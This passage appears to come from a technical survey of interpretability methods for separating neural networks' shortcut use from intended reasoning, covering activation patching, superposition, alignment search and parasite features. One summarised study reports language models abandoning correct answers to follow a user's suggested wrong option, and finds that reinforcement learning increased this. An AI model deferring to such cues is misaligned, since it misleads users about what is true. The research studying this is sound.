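$$\min_{\pi} \sum_i \pi_i \log \pi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \pi_i g_i = 0, \quad \sum_i \pi_i = 1, \quad \pi_i \geq 0.$$

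The vector $g_i$ includes products of the prompt's measured features and its topic, both centred on their averages. Setting the weighted sum to zero removes the correlation between the features and the topic, and minimising the first expression keeps the weights as even as possible. Another set of weights also accounts for the layer's activations.

After the adjustment, the effects were spread more evenly across the layers, especially in Bloomz. Fotouhi and colleagues conclude that toxicity is less localised than it seems when topic is ignored. Their evidence is preliminary. Adjusting for topic made a visible difference, which is surprising because the topic clusters differed little in toxicity (from 6.6% to 8.7% for Bloomz and from 4.8% to 5.9% for Phi-3-mini). Some of the change could come from the weighting itself. An obvious check would be to switch off the layers and measure toxicity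 again, which they leave to future work.

Weighting, unlike patching, also requires every prompt to have some chance of occurring with any given set of activations. Strictly speaking, no prompt meets this requirement, because a prompt completely determines a layer's activations. Fotouhi and colleagues reduce the problem by compressing the prompts and activations to 25 dimensions each, but this discards some of the information they want to study.

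They present their method as a correction to activation patching, but they compare it with a version of their own weighting method that leaves out the topic. The experiment therefore doesn't show that patching gave a wrong answer, and a patching pair that differs only in the cue already holds the topic fixed.

Their concern does apply to badly matched pairs. If one prompt is an insult about a politician and the other is a polite question about soup, patching will correctly find components that carry the effect of switching between them. But some of these components may respond to politics, so it would be wrong to call them all the route for toxicity. Two prompts about the same politician would make a better pair. The study also measures the effects of whole layers, not paths, and doesn't separate an intended route from a shortcut.

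### Shared heads for several kinds of hint

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, used well-matched pairs to study why models abandon correct answers. Each multiple-choice question came with and without a cue pointing to a wrong option. They used four kinds of cue:

- a user's suggestion, such as "I think the answer is B"
- an earlier answer falsely attributed to the model
- an irrelevant fact about the wrong option
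- the same question shown earlier with a wrong answer

They focused on questions that a model answered correctly without the cue but incorrectly with it, giving the answer the cue suggested. For each attention head, they reset its output at the end of the prompt to its value without the cue, then ranked the heads by how many correct answers this restored. They then reset the top eight together on questions mostly not used for the ranking. This restored 69% to 92% of the correct answers in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, while resetting random sets of eight heads restored at most 8%. In the larger Qwen-2.5-14B, the effect was spread over more heads.

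The heads weren't specific to one kind of cue. In the two models tested, heads selected using three kinds of cue restored 60% to 98% of the answers changed by the fourth kind. This makes it less likely that the search merely found heads that respond to a particular phrase.

Because everything else in the run keeps the cue, these results measure a total indirect effect through the group of heads. They cover only questions on which the cue changed the model's answer, because the others were excluded. They also don't establish a path. Gupta and colleagues distinguish "reader" heads, which attend to the letter of the suggested option, from "writer" heads, which strongly affect the answer but usually attend elsewhere. They tested the connection between the two only in Gemma-2-2b, where the writers also passed on the effect of three random heads, so the route through the writers was not specific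 to the readers.

Reducing attention to the cue limits this kind of influence, but it weakens the response to correct hints as well as wrong ones. In Gemma-2-2b, cutting attention to "I think the answer is X" to a tenth of its original level removed 75% of the extra wrong answers that the cue produced and 76% of the accuracy gained when X was correct. In a smaller test with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the figures were 85% and 60%. The intervention may therefore be undesirable if the designer wants the model to take users' suggestions into account.

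This study did not trace the route from the question itself to the correct answer. The restored answers show that this route still works once the heads are reset, but not which components it uses or whether it relies on reasoning, memory or another shortcut. When Tulu-3-8B, another model in the study, wrote out its reasoning first, the rate at which it followed the cue fell from 84% to 10% on arithmetic but only from 92% to 64% on knowledge questions. The cue may be easier to override on arithmetic because a model can recompute a sum, but this comparison involved no intervention on the model's components.

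Gupta and colleagues also compared public versions of Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B from before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning, and found that the later versions were more susceptible to cues. Running each version with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers moved its response to suggested answers 61% to 73% of the way to the other's level. In this comparison, the cause is a stage of training rather than a change in the input, and the attention patterns are the mediator.

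For Tulu, swapping attention in some random control sets of layers moved the response as far as swapping it in the six middle layers, but those sets happened to include the main writer head's layer. Swapping attention in new random sets that excluded the middle layers and the layers of the readers and main writer always moved it by less than 30%. The six middle layers therefore matter, but swapping attention elsewhere can also transfer the difference.

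### Image shortcuts spread across layers

In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) also treat training as the cause. They studied image classifiers that learn from misleading data, such as bird photographs in which the background matches the species. They compared networks trained on misleading data with networks trained on clean data, then trained networks with some blocks of layers learning from one dataset and the remaining blocks from the other. They measured errors on clean test images.

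In an invented example, the error rate is 5% when the whole network is trained on clean data and 25% when it is trained on misleading data. It is 12% if only the final classifier is trained on misleading data, and 15% if only the earlier layers, which extract features, are. When the classifier is trained on misleading data, training the earlier layers on misleading data too adds $25 - 12 = 13$ percentage points to the error rate. Tsoy and Konstantinov call this increase spurious feature encoding, because it measures how much the earlier layers increase the classifier's use of the cue. When the classifier is trained on clean data, training the earlier layers on misleading data adds $15 - 5 = 10$ points. They call this increase core feature forgetting, because even a classifier trained on clean data can't recover information that the earlier layers have lost.

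These two measures resemble a total effect and a pure effect, and the 3-point difference between them resembles an interaction. The resemblance isn't exact, because the remaining layers adapt to one another during training rather than being swapped between finished networks.

They divided each of four kinds of network into six blocks and used three image datasets. Two datasets had planted cues, and in the third they manipulated the correlation between gender and hair colour. No single block accounted for the whole increase in error. In the main watermark experiment, the blocks' separate contributions to encoding generally added up to more than 100%, while their contributions to forgetting added up to less than 100%. The model $x + 2m + 3xm$ has the same pattern. Its total effect is 6, but its total direct and total indirect effects add up to 9 and its two pure effects to 3. The pattern in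 the experiment suggests that blocks trained on misleading data reinforce one another.

Earlier layers contributed mostly to encoding the cue, and deeper layers mostly to forgetting the content. A search only for components that carry the cue would miss deep layers that worsen a shortcut by failing to preserve the information needed for the intended reasoning. In pretrained networks fine-tuned on these tasks, the dataset and the type of network explained 87% of the variation in where encoding occurred, so a location found in one network may not apply to another.

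This study measures both reliance on the cue and loss of the content, which the studies of language models mostly don't. But it measures blocks of layers across different training runs, so it doesn't show how much replacing the background behind a bird would change a single trained network's answer through a particular path.

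## What can be learned when both kinds of processing share the same components?

Dividing an effect between a shortcut and the intended reasoning is easiest when the mediators are separable. This means that researchers can change them one at a time, and that each carries either the cue or the content but not both. In the film-review classifier, for example, one attention head would carry the actor's name and another the reviewer's opinion. Trained networks are rarely this tidy, and separability can fail in three ways:

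- One component carries both the cue and the content, so overwriting it changes both.
- The cue and the content always change together in the available inputs.
- Later layers combine the two non-linearly, so the effect of one depends on the other.

Each problem can occur without the others, and each rules out different measurements.

### One component, two signals

Take an invented film-review classifier. Let $s$ be 1 if a review contains the actor's name that went with positive reviews in training, and let $r$ be 1 if the reviewer liked the film. The network stores these in two neurons,

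$$h_1 = s + r, \qquad h_2 = s - r,$$

and its output is $Y = \alpha s + \beta r$. Written in terms of the neurons, the output is

$$Y = \frac{\alpha + \beta}{2}\, h_1 + \frac{\alpha - \beta}{2}\, h_2.$$

One version of this network has $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 9$, so it mostly uses the opinion. Another has $\alpha = 9$ and $\beta = 1$, so it mostly uses the name. The table compares how much of each change travels through each neuron in the two versions, starting from $s = r = 0$.

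| Network | Change | Through $h_1$ | Through $h_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 1$ | Name and opinion | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| | Name only | 5 | −4 | 1 |
| | Opinion only | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| $\alpha = 9$ | Name and opinion | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| | Name only | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| | Opinion only | 5 | −4 | 1 |

When both the name and the opinion change, $h_1$ goes from 0 to 2 and $h_2$ stays at 0, so patching assigns the whole effect to $h_1$ in both networks, although one relies nine times as much on the name as the other. When only the name changes, the effects through the two neurons add up to $\alpha$, which is 1 in one network and 9 in the other. But the effect through $h_1$ is 5 in both networks, and the effect through $h_2$ is −4 in the first and 4 in the second, so neither neuron's score measures reliance on the name.

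This network has no interactions, so noising and denoising give the same scores and the order of patching doesn't matter. Small interactions therefore don't show that components carry separate signals.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), defines superposition by the directions in which a network stores its features. Features are in superposition if their directions overlap and a decoder can still recover each feature's value to within some tolerance. Overlap is unavoidable when a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. In the invented network, the name moves the two neurons along $(1, 1)$ and the opinion moves them along $(1, -1)$. The signals look mixed only because we examined single neurons. Their directions are perpendicular, so they are not in superposition, and $h_1 + h_2$ depends only on the name while $h_1 - h_2$ depends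 only on the opinion.

For an example of true superposition, suppose the network has a single neuron, $h = s - r$. A later layer can read the name from the positive part of $h$ and the opinion from the negative part. This works unless both are present, in which case $h$ is 0, just as when both are absent. Shi and colleagues calculate how much this ambiguity matters for two independent features. If each is present in 1% of inputs, they coincide in 0.01%, and this readout recovers about 99% of the variance in each. The best linear readout recovers half, so a simple probe could miss a cue that the network can read.

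However, a cue is useful as a shortcut because it often accompanies the content, so such coincidences would be common. Shi and colleagues note that features that often occur together may need separate directions, or may end up with partly overlapping ones. Suppose the directions for name and opinion have a cosine similarity of 0.6 (1 means identical and 0 perpendicular). A component that reads along the opinion's direction then receives $r + 0.6s$. If it multiplies this by 5, the name adds 3 to the output through a component that looks like part of the intended reasoning. Labelling the component "intended" would hide this reliance on the name.

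A neuron that responds to several features doesn't prove superposition, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. Shi and colleagues describe models in which random starting weights put several features on one neuron even though each could have had its own. The distinction matters because the right change of coordinates, if found, can fully separate perpendicular features, but no linear change of coordinates can give each feature its own axis when features outnumber dimensions.

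### Changing one concept changes others

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how well researchers can change one concept at a time inside a network. They used a grammar to generate sentences with known values for four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Most of the resulting features predicted only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features.

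This suggested that changing a feature would change only its own concept. To test this, they took the feature most strongly correlated with each concept value, such as "positive sentiment", and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. They then used classifiers on the model's final layer to measure how the log-odds of every concept value changed. Their selectivity score is the change in the intended value divided by the sum of the changes in the values of the other concepts.

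Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model and autoencoder. A score of 0.25 means that the unwanted changes add up to four times the intended one. Each unwanted change could still be small, because the sum covers seven to nine other values. Setting a feature to five times its normal maximum may also cause side effects that smaller changes would not. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a feature responding only to the actor's name will affect only what depends on the name.

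They also changed two features at once and compared the result with the sum of the two separate effects. The sum predicted the joint effect almost perfectly ($R^2$ between 0.98 and 1.00). The features therefore barely interacted, even though each affected several concepts, as in the invented network with $h_1$ and $h_2$. Mueller, Lee and colleagues conclude that a lack of interaction between two mechanisms' components doesn't establish that the mechanisms are independent.

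Correlations in the autoencoders' training data don't seem to explain the side effects. Selectivity was low whether the correlation between two concept values was 0.1 or 0.9. But the language models stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't show how a model represents a cue and content that were correlated in its own training.

### When the cue and the content never vary apart

Now suppose that $s$ always equals $r$, so every favourable review contains the actor's name and no unfavourable one does. The output is then always either 0 or 10, from which we can learn only that $\alpha + \beta = 10$. For example, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ could be 1 and 9, 9 and 1, or 15 and −5.

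Looking inside the network as it processes these reviews doesn't help tell the two versions of the classifier apart. They differ only in the weight on $h_2$, which is −4 in one and 4 in the other, and $h_2 = s - r$ is always 0 on these reviews. Training on such data wouldn't determine the weight either. Gradient descent adjusts an output weight in proportion to the activation it multiplies, so this weight would keep its random starting value unless something else, such as a penalty on large weights, changed it. How much the network relies on the name could then depend on that starting value.

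We can still set $s = 1$ and $r = 0$ by hand, which puts both neurons at 1. This state never occurs in ordinary runs, where $h_1$ is 0 or 2 and $h_2$ is 0. The output will correctly show how the network responds to this state, but the response matters only if inputs that produce the state could occur. In the earlier example of stars and moons, someone can easily draw a star in a new corner, and we want to predict the network's response to that picture. But no sentence combines the meaning of "What is 50 times 20?" with the damage caused by blanking out the 50, so a patched state meant to represent this combination doesn't correspond to any real input.

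According to Mueller, Lee and colleagues, no method can separate two completely correlated concepts without further assumptions, but a couple of examples in which the concepts differ make separation possible in theory.

Medical researchers face the same problem when the parts of a treatment always occur together. Robins and colleagues discuss a trial in which people either smoke ordinary cigarettes or quit, so nobody gets nicotine without the rest of the smoke, or the rest of the smoke without nicotine. *Estimation of Personalized Effects Associated With Causal Pathways* (2018) points out that the two can be separated in principle, since a nicotine patch delivers nicotine without smoke. The question is whether researchers can use the trial to predict the effects of nicotine-free cigarettes.

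It can if nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, the rest of the smoke doesn't affect blood pressure, and no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and heart attacks. In an invented example, 20% of people who quit have high blood pressure, compared with 50% of smokers. Among smokers, 10% of those with high blood pressure have a heart attack and 4% of the others do. Smokers of nicotine-free cigarettes would have the blood pressure of people who quit but otherwise the risks of smokers, which gives

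$$0.2 \times 10\% + 0.8 \times 4\% = 5.2\%,$$

compared with 7% for ordinary smokers. The calculation works because some smokers have normal blood pressure, so the trial already includes people who inhale smoke but have normal blood pressure.

Robins and colleagues prove that, without hidden variables, such a prediction is possible only if no variable responds directly to both parts of the treatment. Perfect correlation between the parts therefore does not always prevent the prediction, but it does when they share a component. In the invented classifier, the name and the opinion are perfectly correlated, and $h_1$ and $h_2$ each respond directly to both.

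Even a successful prediction may not show how much of an effect passes through a particular path. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect* (2025) argues that the effect of one part of a treatment can differ from the indirect effect through a mediator when the treatment also affects another variable that influences both the mediator and the outcome. For example, knowing what would happen without nicotine may not tell us how much of the harm from smoking passes through blood pressure.

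### When the content matters only alongside the cue

Suppose a classifier counts a favourable opinion only if the review also contains the actor's name, so that its output is $Y = 10sr$. The whole effect then comes from the interaction between the name and the opinion, as with the drug that works only together with the proteins it activates, so no part of it can be attributed to either alone. This would be true even if separate neurons stored the name and the opinion and we could set each neuron at will.

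Networks can easily compute such gates, including from shared components. In the network with $h_1 = s + r$, a later neuron that outputs the positive part of $h_1 - 1$ is active only when both the name and the favourable opinion are present. Shi and colleagues describe a mathematical construction that computes a gate for every pair in a large set of features. Each neuron connects to a random selection of features and becomes active when at least two of them are present. A decoder reads off a given pair by averaging the neurons connected to both features. A signal for "this name and a favourable opinion" could therefore be spread over many neurons that are also used for other pairs.

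Finding such a signal doesn't show that the model uses it. The survey also reports that suitable random one-layer networks already make all these pairs readable, so a successful probe could detect a combination of cue and content that doesn't influence the answer.

Gates are especially hard to detect when the cue and the content never vary independently. The table compares four networks that would be indistinguishable in that case.

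| Output | Neither | Both | Cue only | Content only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s + 9r$ | 0 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| $9s + r$ | 0 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| $10sr$ | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| $10\max(s, r)$ | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The "neither" and "both" columns alone can't show whether the network uses the cue, the content, either one, or only the combination. Adding the two missing columns distinguishes these four cases.

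### What remains measurable

If the cue can vary on its own, we can still measure its total effect, however the network stores it. In the invented classifier, changing the name alone has an effect of 1 or 9, and recombining $h_1$ and $h_2$ into other coordinates wouldn't change that effect. With a gate, the effect depends on the content, so we need to report it separately for each kind of content. For $10sr$, the name's effect is 0 in unfavourable reviews and 10 in favourable ones.

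This works even when a model represents the cue and the content in similar ways. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) shows this by testing whether language models can tell if syllogisms are valid. The content is the logical form, and the cue is whether the conclusion is true in the real world. For example, "Some dogs are cats" is false, but it follows validly from "All canines are cats" and "All canines are dogs". The 1,280 syllogisms included all four combinations of validity and plausibility.

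Their accuracy figures for Qwen2.5-32B translate into the following percentages of "valid" answers.

| Syllogism | Implausible conclusion | Plausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 2.0 | 32.5 |
| Valid | 60.9 | 100.0 |

A plausible conclusion raised the rate of "valid" answers by 30.5 percentage points for invalid syllogisms and by 39.1 for valid ones. These differences estimate the cue's total effect, but they compare different syllogisms rather than matched pairs, so other differences in wording may contribute. Bertolazzi and colleagues use the average of the two, about 35 points, as their measure of bias.

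Plausibility and validity had similar directions inside the models. For each concept, subtracting the average activations for one answer from those for the other gave a vector pointing from "invalid" to "valid" or from "false" to "true". In the two main models, the cosine similarity between these vectors was 0.48 to 0.64 in the layers where they could control answers. The validity vector was much less similar to the vectors for two unrelated concepts, with values between −0.17 and 0.13. In some late layers, the plausibility vector could also flip judgements of validity, and the validity vector could flip judgements of plausibility.

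The vectors come from the position just before the model answers, so some of this similarity may arise because "true" and "valid" are similar answers. Similarity is also an unreliable guide to how much a model relies on plausibility. Greater similarity went with greater bias across model and prompt combinations, but asking the models to reason in writing greatly reduced the bias (from about 35 points to 10 in Qwen2.5-32B) without a significant change in similarity across models. The four-way comparison measures reliance on plausibility more directly.

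The same figures illustrate another partial answer, which is to report the range of shares across the possible orders of change. Going from an invalid, implausible syllogism to a valid, plausible one raises the rate of "valid" answers by 98 percentage points. Plausibility accounts for 31% of this increase if it changes first and 40% if it changes second, a range narrow enough to be informative. For the gated network $10sr$, the range runs from 0% to 100%, which correctly shows that no single share would be meaningful. We can't compute this range for networks that we can test only on inputs where $s = r$, because it requires inputs with the cue or the content alone.

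We can also measure the effect through a set of components treated as one block, as Zhou and Wodtke do with medical mediators. If we overwrite $h_1$ and $h_2$ together with their values from a run in which only the name changed, the output changes by the full 1 or 9. A block must leave something out to be useful, because patching a transformer's entire residual stream after some layer, at every token position, always transmits the whole effect and so reveals nothing about the shortcut. Replacing a shared component with random draws, as in interventional effects, doesn't separate the signals either, because every draw contains both.

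We generally can't assign a unique percentage of the answer to the shortcut. The network $s + 9r$ is an exception, because we can vary the cue and the content separately and their effects add up. When both change, the cue accounts for 10% of the effect. But that 10% is the share due to a change in the input. If the network stores its signals in $h_1$ and $h_2$, neither neuron's share of the effect is 10%.

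### Are partial answers enough?

Many practical decisions don't require knowing what share of a classifier's answers came from the intended reasoning. Someone who wants to remove the influence of an actor's name, for example, can try an intervention and measure the name's total effect again. Eshuijs and colleagues did this by switching off a few heads, without first working out that share.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also reduced a bias without separating the two routes. They subtracted the average activations in the plausibility task from those in the validity task, scaled the result by 1.5, and added it at one layer while the model judged validity. In Qwen2.5-32B, the bias fell from about 35 percentage points to 7, and accuracy rose from 81.6% to 82.2%. They chose the layer by comparing results across layers, so the improvement may be somewhat smaller on new data.

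The effects of a change can still be useful for prediction when they include side effects. In the experiments by Mueller, Lee and colleagues, changing a feature affected several concepts, but the combined effect of two changes was the sum of their separate effects. A developer could therefore measure each change once and predict the result of combining two, even if no feature corresponds to exactly one concept.

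As the syllogism repair also illustrates, a smaller cue effect doesn't show that the model has switched to the intended reasoning. The overall accuracy that Bertolazzi and colleagues report is the average over the four kinds of syllogism. If this also holds after the repair, their figures imply that accuracy fell from about 99% to 86% on cases where plausibility and validity agree, and rose from 64% to 79% on cases where they conflict. The repair made the model much less dependent on plausibility but hardly better at judging validity overall. The model could be relying on another cue or guessing more often.

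Partial answers are also insufficient for predicting behaviour on inputs we can't yet construct. Suppose one model refuses requests because it recognises toxicity and another because it recognises superficial correlates of toxicity, as in the earlier example from *The Quest for the Right Mediator* by Mueller and colleagues. If toxicity and its correlates always occur together in the available tests, both models will have the same total effect and the same effect through any block that contains the relevant components. They may still behave differently when a harmless request mentions a demographic group. Knowing that $\alpha + \beta = 10$ doesn't help predict this difference, because the new behaviour depends on $\alpha$ alone. The most useful next step would be to find or write even a few requests that contain toxicity or its correlates, but not both.

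Some cues, such as the word "not", have both legitimate and illegitimate effects. If both pass through the same block, the effect measured through that block doesn't separate them any better than the total effect does. Measuring the illegitimate part would require components that carry it separately, or at least a set of sentences in which the presence of "not" and its effect on the meaning vary independently.

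## Can learned directions or features separate the two pathways?

In the invented classifier with neurons $h_1 = s + r$ and $h_2 = s - r$, neither neuron separates the actor's name $s$ from the reviewer's opinion $r$, but their sum and difference do. If researchers could find such combinations in a real network, they could patch the name and the opinion one at a time. They can search for directions that behave like a chosen variable, break activations into features and look for useful ones, or train new components that separate the concepts. Each method has its own measure of success, and a good score may not mean that the network uses those variables.

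### Searching for a chosen variable

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. DAS starts from a hypothesis written as a small algorithm, such as one with a variable for the name, a variable for the opinion and a rule for combining them. It then learns an alignment map, a change of coordinates in which certain coordinates should play the role of each variable.

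In the original version, the map is a rotation $R$. We run the network on a base input and a source input, rotate both activation vectors, copy the coordinates for one variable from source to base, rotate back and finish the base run. If $P$ selects the copied coordinates, the new activation is

$$h' = R^{-1}\left[(I - P)Rh_b + PRh_s\right].$$

The algorithm predicts the output after each swap. Gradient descent adjusts $R$, but not the network's weights, until the patched outputs match the predictions as closely as possible. The method succeeds if interchange intervention accuracy is high, meaning that the network and the algorithm give the same output after a large proportion of swaps.

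Suppose the base review is favourable and lacks the name ($s = 0$, $r = 1$), while the source review is unfavourable and contains it ($s = 1$, $r = 0$). Copying the name from the source into the base should produce 10, the output for a favourable review with the name. Copying $h_1$ has no effect because it is 1 in both reviews, and copying $h_2$ copies the opinion as well as the name. Rotating the two neurons by 45° gives one coordinate that depends only on the name, and copying that coordinate produces 10.

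With DAS, researchers originally had to find the right number of coordinates by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that also learns this number. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of DAS that allows any invertible map and sets aside some coordinates for activity irrelevant to the algorithm.

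Geiger, Wu and colleagues reached 100% accuracy with DAS on two tasks. In one, a small network judged whether two pairs of objects had the same relation, equal or unequal, and DAS found variables for the equality of each pair. In the other, a language model judged whether one sentence followed from another that differed by a single word, and DAS found a variable for whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". However, this variable could be split into two representations, one for each word, so the coordinates encoded the two words rather than the entailment relation between them.

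The same could happen in a shortcut test. A variable for "these sentences conflict" might score 100% because its coordinates hold the relevant words, and a later layer might apply a keyword rule to those words.

### Breaking activations into features

A sparse autoencoder, which Marks and colleagues used in their gender repair, requires no hypothesis about the task. To rebuild an activation vector $h$ from a few directions, a common version minimises

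$$\left\lVert h - \sum_i f_i d_i \right\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|,$$

where $d_i$ is a direction of length 1 and $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is active. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second keeps most features at zero, so by its own standard the autoencoder succeeds if it reconstructs activations well from few features. A shortcut test needs more than that. Some features must carry the name and others the opinion, and changing one set must leave the other concept alone. Nothing in the objective refers to the network's output, and the side effects that Mueller, Lee and colleagues measured show how far apart the two standards can be.

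The sparsity penalty can favour mixing the cue with the content. Suppose the name and a favourable opinion each add a vector of length 1 to the activation, in perpendicular directions. On a review with both, two separate features incur a penalty of $1 + 1 = 2$ (times $\lambda$), but a single feature along the diagonal incurs only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. If the two usually occur together, this difference tends to push the autoencoder towards the merged feature. Someone who sees that feature respond to favourable reviews may label it "favourable opinion" and keep it.

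### Several algorithms can fit one network

DAS lets us test a particular hypothesis, but a rival hypothesis may score just as well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) found that more than one explanation can fit the same network, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability.

Suppose a classifier answers "positive" only if a review contains the actor's name ($a = 1$), contains "good" ($b = 1$) and doesn't contain "not" ($c = 1$). It stores these facts along three separate directions and checks whether $a + b + c$ exceeds 2.5. One algorithm that could describe this classifier first works out the opinion from $b$ and $c$, then combines it with the name. Another first combines the name with "good", then checks for "not". We can test the first by copying $b$ and $c$ together from a source review, and the second by copying $a$ and $b$ together. In both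 tests, the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction 100% of the time. Only the first algorithm has an intermediate step that resembles understanding the opinion, but the network just adds three numbers and has no intermediate step.

More flexible maps make the problem worse. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if the alignment map can be arbitrarily complex. A perfect score obtained without limits on the map's complexity therefore gives no information about the network.

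The obvious response, allowing only linear maps, assumes that networks store variables linearly. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, but later work has made the assumption look less safe. Linear maps may therefore miss a real variable, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow.

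### The patching illusion

Linear maps can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) describes how patching a single direction inside an MLP layer can create an effect that the network doesn't normally produce. The patched direction combines two others. The "disconnected" direction differs between the two inputs but doesn't affect the layer's output. The "dormant" direction can influence the output but has nearly the same value on both inputs. Patching either one alone therefore does almost nothing.

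If the inputs differ by 4 along the disconnected direction, they differ by $4/\sqrt{2} \approx 2.83$ along the diagonal between it and the dormant direction. Patching along this diagonal adds a step of that length, which moves the activation by 2 in each of the two original directions. The movement in the dormant direction changes the output, even though the activation along that direction was the same in both ordinary runs. Makelov and colleagues prove that, in this setting, weighting the two directions equally produces the largest effect, so a method that searches for large effects tends to find this illusion.

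Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that an intervention isn't suspect merely because it uses directions that have no effect on the output of later weights. Even the direction in which a network stores a variable may lie partly along these directions, so we could split it into a part with no effect and a part with an effect, as above.

This seems right as far as it goes, so the presence of an ignored part can't be the test for an illusion. The important fact in the example is that the effective part doesn't change between ordinary runs. If it did, the patch would be reproducing something the network does by itself. With real activations, "nearly the same value" is a matter of degree, so the two sides could reasonably disagree about a particular case.

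### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) report a more general symptom in *Whose Effect Is It?*. On a benchmark of grammatical tasks, patching directions learned by DAS typically scores two to three times as high as patching the whole activation vector that contains them. Patching the whole vector gives the indirect effect through that location, so it is hard to see how part of the vector could carry twice that effect.

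If we split a vector into perpendicular parts and patch each one separately, their effects add up to approximately the whole vector's effect when the output is close to linear over the range of the change. In that case, one part can have a larger effect than the whole vector only if the remaining parts change the output in the opposite direction.

The invented classifier shows how this misleads a search. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 9$, changing only the name has an effect of 1, the sum of 5 through $h_1$ and $-4$ through $h_2$. The single direction with the largest effect on such pairs is very close to $h_1$ and has an effect of about 5.03. The direction that carries only the name has an effect of 1, so a search for large effects would reject it.

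DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding larger effects. In a small Qwen model judging film reviews, intervening on a direction learned this way at a site just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. With cross-entropy, DAS also found effects at sites where patching the whole state had no significant effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the objective, penalising any departure from the input's true total effect, and the learned effects fell close to that total across fourteen models. This is good evidence that much of the excess comes from the training objective.

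Comparing a learned direction with the whole state takes little compute and is worth doing, but a direction that passes this comparison may still be the wrong one. In the invented classifier, patching along $(5, -4)$ also gives the name an effect of exactly 1, although this direction is almost parallel to the opinion's (cosine similarity 0.99). The patch keeps a small part of the name's change and applies it where the output is most sensitive.

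### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that an alignment map can join two unrelated directions. They begin by imagining an English language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. They then add a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female but has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves the same on every input. Yet a map can link this neuron to the direction that controls the verb, so that copying "gender" from a sentence about a woman into one about a man changes "is" to "are".

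A discriminative direction is one along which inputs with some feature all lie above a threshold $\delta_{disc}$ and inputs without the feature all lie below $-\delta_{disc}$. A steering direction is one along which activations above $\delta_{steer}$ give one kind of output and activations below $-\delta_{steer}$ give the other. A map finds a parasite feature when it uses the discriminative direction to push the network along the steering direction, although the two directions operate independently in the network.

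A general linear map can do this because it can read along one direction and write along another. If the directions are perpendicular unit vectors $\psi_D$ and $\psi_S$, the map can be built so that swapping one coordinate gives

$$h' = h_b + \langle \psi_D,\, h_s - h_b \rangle\,(\psi_D + \lambda \psi_S).$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly the difference in the feature pushes the output. Their theorem says that a suitable map exists if there is room for $\lambda$ between two bounds:

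$$\frac{\varepsilon_{max} + \delta_{steer}}{2\,\delta_{disc}} < \lambda < \frac{\varepsilon_{gap}}{\varepsilon_{spread}}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_{max}$ is the furthest ordinary activations reach along the steering direction, $\varepsilon_{gap}$ is the closest they come to a steering threshold, and $\varepsilon_{spread}$ is the largest difference along the discriminative direction between inputs of the same class. The lower bound ensures that a swap between classes sets the output to the source's class, and the upper bound ensures that a swap within a class doesn't change it. The theorem also covers directions that aren't perpendicular, as long as they aren't parallel.

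For example, let $\delta_{disc} = 1$, $\delta_{steer} = 2$, $\varepsilon_{max} = 3$, $\varepsilon_{gap} = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon_{spread} = 0.1$. Then $\lambda$ can be any value between 2.5 and 5. With $\lambda = 3$, a swap between classes moves the activation by more than 6 along the steering direction, enough to take it from $-3$ to above 2. A swap within a class moves it by at most 0.3, which is less than $\varepsilon_{gap}$. These numbers don't depend on whether the network uses the feature to choose the output.

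The proof also requires a condition that the theorem doesn't list: the network's outputs must match the algorithm's before any swap. Swapping between inputs of the same class leaves the output unchanged, so the output after the swap is correct only if the original was. A model that adds numbers correctly meets this condition, but one that writes "is" after both "the man" and "the woman" doesn't meet it for the gender rule. The gender experiment can therefore test only whether swaps shift the output in the intended direction.

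Rotations read and write along the same direction and can't amplify the push. The paper proves a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions, including $\delta_{disc} > \varepsilon_{max} + \delta_{steer}$. In the example, $\delta_{disc}$ would have to be above 5 instead of 1.

### From gender to verbs, and from carrying to addition

The experiments used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the whole activation vector, then applies a linear transformation to two of the coordinates. The swap copies the first of those two coordinates.

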